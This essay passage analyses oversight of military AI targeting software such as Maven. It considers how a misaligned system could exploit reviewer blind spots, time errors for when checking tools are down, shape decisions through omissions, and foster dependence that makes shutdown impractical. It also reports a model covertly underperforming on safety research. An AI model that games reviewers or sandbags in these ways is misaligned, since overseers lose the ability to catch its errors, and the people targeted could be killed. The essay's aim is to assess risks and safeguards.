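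To exploit this, the system would need information about what reviewers miss, and each approval or rejection it can see provides some. It could learn that the captain never checks dates, or that her cell approves more in the last two hours of a shift. Gan and Gan raise the related possibility of errors timed for when a checking tool that people normally rely on is out of service.

Training can select for errors that reviewers miss, even if the AI has no hidden aim. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which concerns AI agents that do safety research, argues that training on human feedback optimises their work to look correct to human judges. The errors that remain will tend to be ones the judges don't notice. The same could happen if a developer trained targeting software on reviewers' approvals. Reviewers would notice fewer bad nominations and the override rate would fall,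 whether the software had improved or its mistakes had become more convincing.

A planted-target test that uses ordinary mistakes would therefore overstate how well a cell could resist a misaligned system. The team writing the fakes would have to look for the ones that reviewers are most likely to miss, perhaps with another AI model's help, and report the lowest catch rate along with the average.

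### Scoring names and making plans

Lavender, as the Israeli officers described it, gave people scores. Such a classifier can be badly wrong and can repeat one mistake across thousands of names, and an enemy might learn to manipulate it. But a program that only turns phone records into a number does not plan how to get an officer to approve a name. The danger is that people die because the scores are wrong and nobody checks them. Independent checks of a random sample would measure that danger fairly well.

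A general model that plans has more ways to influence a decision. The language models in Maven suggest courses of action and, according to CSIS, can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. Such a model may choose which reports to summarise, which options to list and how to describe the risks of each. If it had an unintended aim, it could pursue that aim through many small choices that each looked reasonable. Reviewers who checked a random sample of nominations might find nothing wrong, because the nominations might all be accurate and the harm might lie in what the model left out.

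There is no public evidence that any military AI has selectively underperformed. But OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research, so such behavior is at least possible in a current system.

The Pentagon is moving towards systems that can do more by themselves. Stanley told Congress that GenAI.mil had deployed over 60,000 AI agents, and that his office and European Command were developing an "Agentic Warfighting" project for decision-making and process automation. Most of the 60,000 probably do office work. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, argues that the urgent change is the spread of modern AI into a wider range of military uses than those of earlier, more bounded systems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would rather solve planning problems with narrow tools than with one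 large agentic model that "does it all". That would limit what a misaligned model could influence and make each part easier to test.

### The case against alarm

Approving targets carelessly is still far from losing control of an army. Software that nominates a warehouse as a target has no standing command over weapons. People still load the missiles, fuel the aircraft and launch the strike, and they can stop. Admiral Cooper wrote in March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Even if some of those decisions are hasty, a commander who becomes suspicious can close the software and cancel the day's target list.

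A misaligned AI would also gain little from most bad strikes. Bombing a flour warehouse wouldn't give it money, computers or protection from being switched off. Survivors, journalists and satellites record strikes, and a campaign that made no military sense would soon attract attention. An AI system with hidden aims might do better by being useful and not tampering with the target list.

These are good reasons to think that rubber-stamped target lists will not, by themselves, let an AI take control. They are weaker evidence that anyone would notice a misaligned system early. The people who load a missile usually know nothing about the target beyond what the order says, so they might refuse a wildly strange order but not a plausible false one. A visible strike also doesn't reveal how the target was chosen. Everyone agrees that an American missile killed al-Rawi, but Central Command still can't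 say whether AI helped to choose the target. If a system leaves a target off the list, there is no strike to investigate.

### When refusing becomes impractical

The main reply to the case against alarm is that people can lose the practical ability to switch a system off while keeping the formal power to do so. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose influence step by step, without any AI seizing power. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation, and that need weakens as AI takes over the work. On this view, a general could keep the right to reject an AI-generated list long after losing the staff who could write another.

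Targeting gives the argument some support. If 20 people now do the work of 2,000, a command that switched off Maven in the middle of a war would need 1,980 more people and could not find them quickly. Hvylya quotes Joe O'Callaghan, an official at the geospatial agency, as saying "Every commander is using the AI". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list pressure to cut people and time among the risks of such software, and warn that it could weaken human agency and leave forces less resilient if the AI fails.

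They also describe how the dependence could spread to planning air operations. The current planning cycle takes 72 hours. If a new target arrives late, planners must take aircraft from other missions, which disrupts further missions. In all but the simplest cases, people can't work through these changes in time, but software could. Once commanders had built a campaign around late changes, going back to manual planning would mean giving up those changes.

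People's skills may also fade when they rely on AI. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4 percent of procedures before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so patients or working conditions may also have changed. In Gan and Gan's own model, an organisation with a better automated checker has less reason to keep its people in practice. They illustrate this with hypothetical figures. An organisation with the best checker catches 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works and 21.5 percent when it first fails, compared with 86.8 and 75.0 percent for an organisation with the weakest checker.

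The Pentagon's break with Anthropic showed how awkward it can be to drop a model. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. CSIS reports that Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily turn on other models in classified systems. He added that this would never happen again. Having several suppliers would make it easier to refuse any one model, but wouldn't help a commander who needed to work without AI.

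Dependence is not inevitable. Regulators chose to make pilots and reactor operators keep practicing skills that automation had made less necessary. A force can also accept fewer strikes a day. That would be easiest in a small campaign and hardest in a war with China, where commanders would have the most reason to fear that slowing down meant losing.

### How much warning remains

If the Israeli officers' accounts are accurate, mistaken strikes that a reviewer should have stopped have already happened, so on either view it is too late for advance warning of them.

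The case against alarm implies that loss of control is years away. AI systems would first need authority to order and launch attacks across many units without human involvement, and the Pentagon would have to buy the weapons, approve them in review or waive the review, and field them. Its Autonomous Warfare Command isn't due until October 2027. Budget requests and contracts would give outsiders some notice, except of secret programmes. This timeline is a judgment based on how slowly armed forces buy equipment, and a long war could shorten it.

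If the danger is dependence on AI, the number of people who can still do the work unaided determines how much time is left to act. In a simple example from Gan and Gan, an organisation loses 10 percent of its checking ability each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. The organisation needs about 37 percent more ability than the minimum when it starts training. With less, it will fall below the minimum before the training helps, so a warning sign that appears only when reviewers are barely coping comes too late.

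Nobody has published the figures needed for this calculation for a targeting cell. The cuts to civilian-harm staff and the shortage of targeting specialists aren't encouraging. Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 50,000 a year later, doubling roughly every nine months. At that pace, in about four and a half years it would reach the three million users Stanley has in mind. Targeting staff would become dependent much sooner than most, because they were among the first to use it. Commands could gain time by having some cells build part of their lists without the software every quarter and recording how many errors those cells catch.
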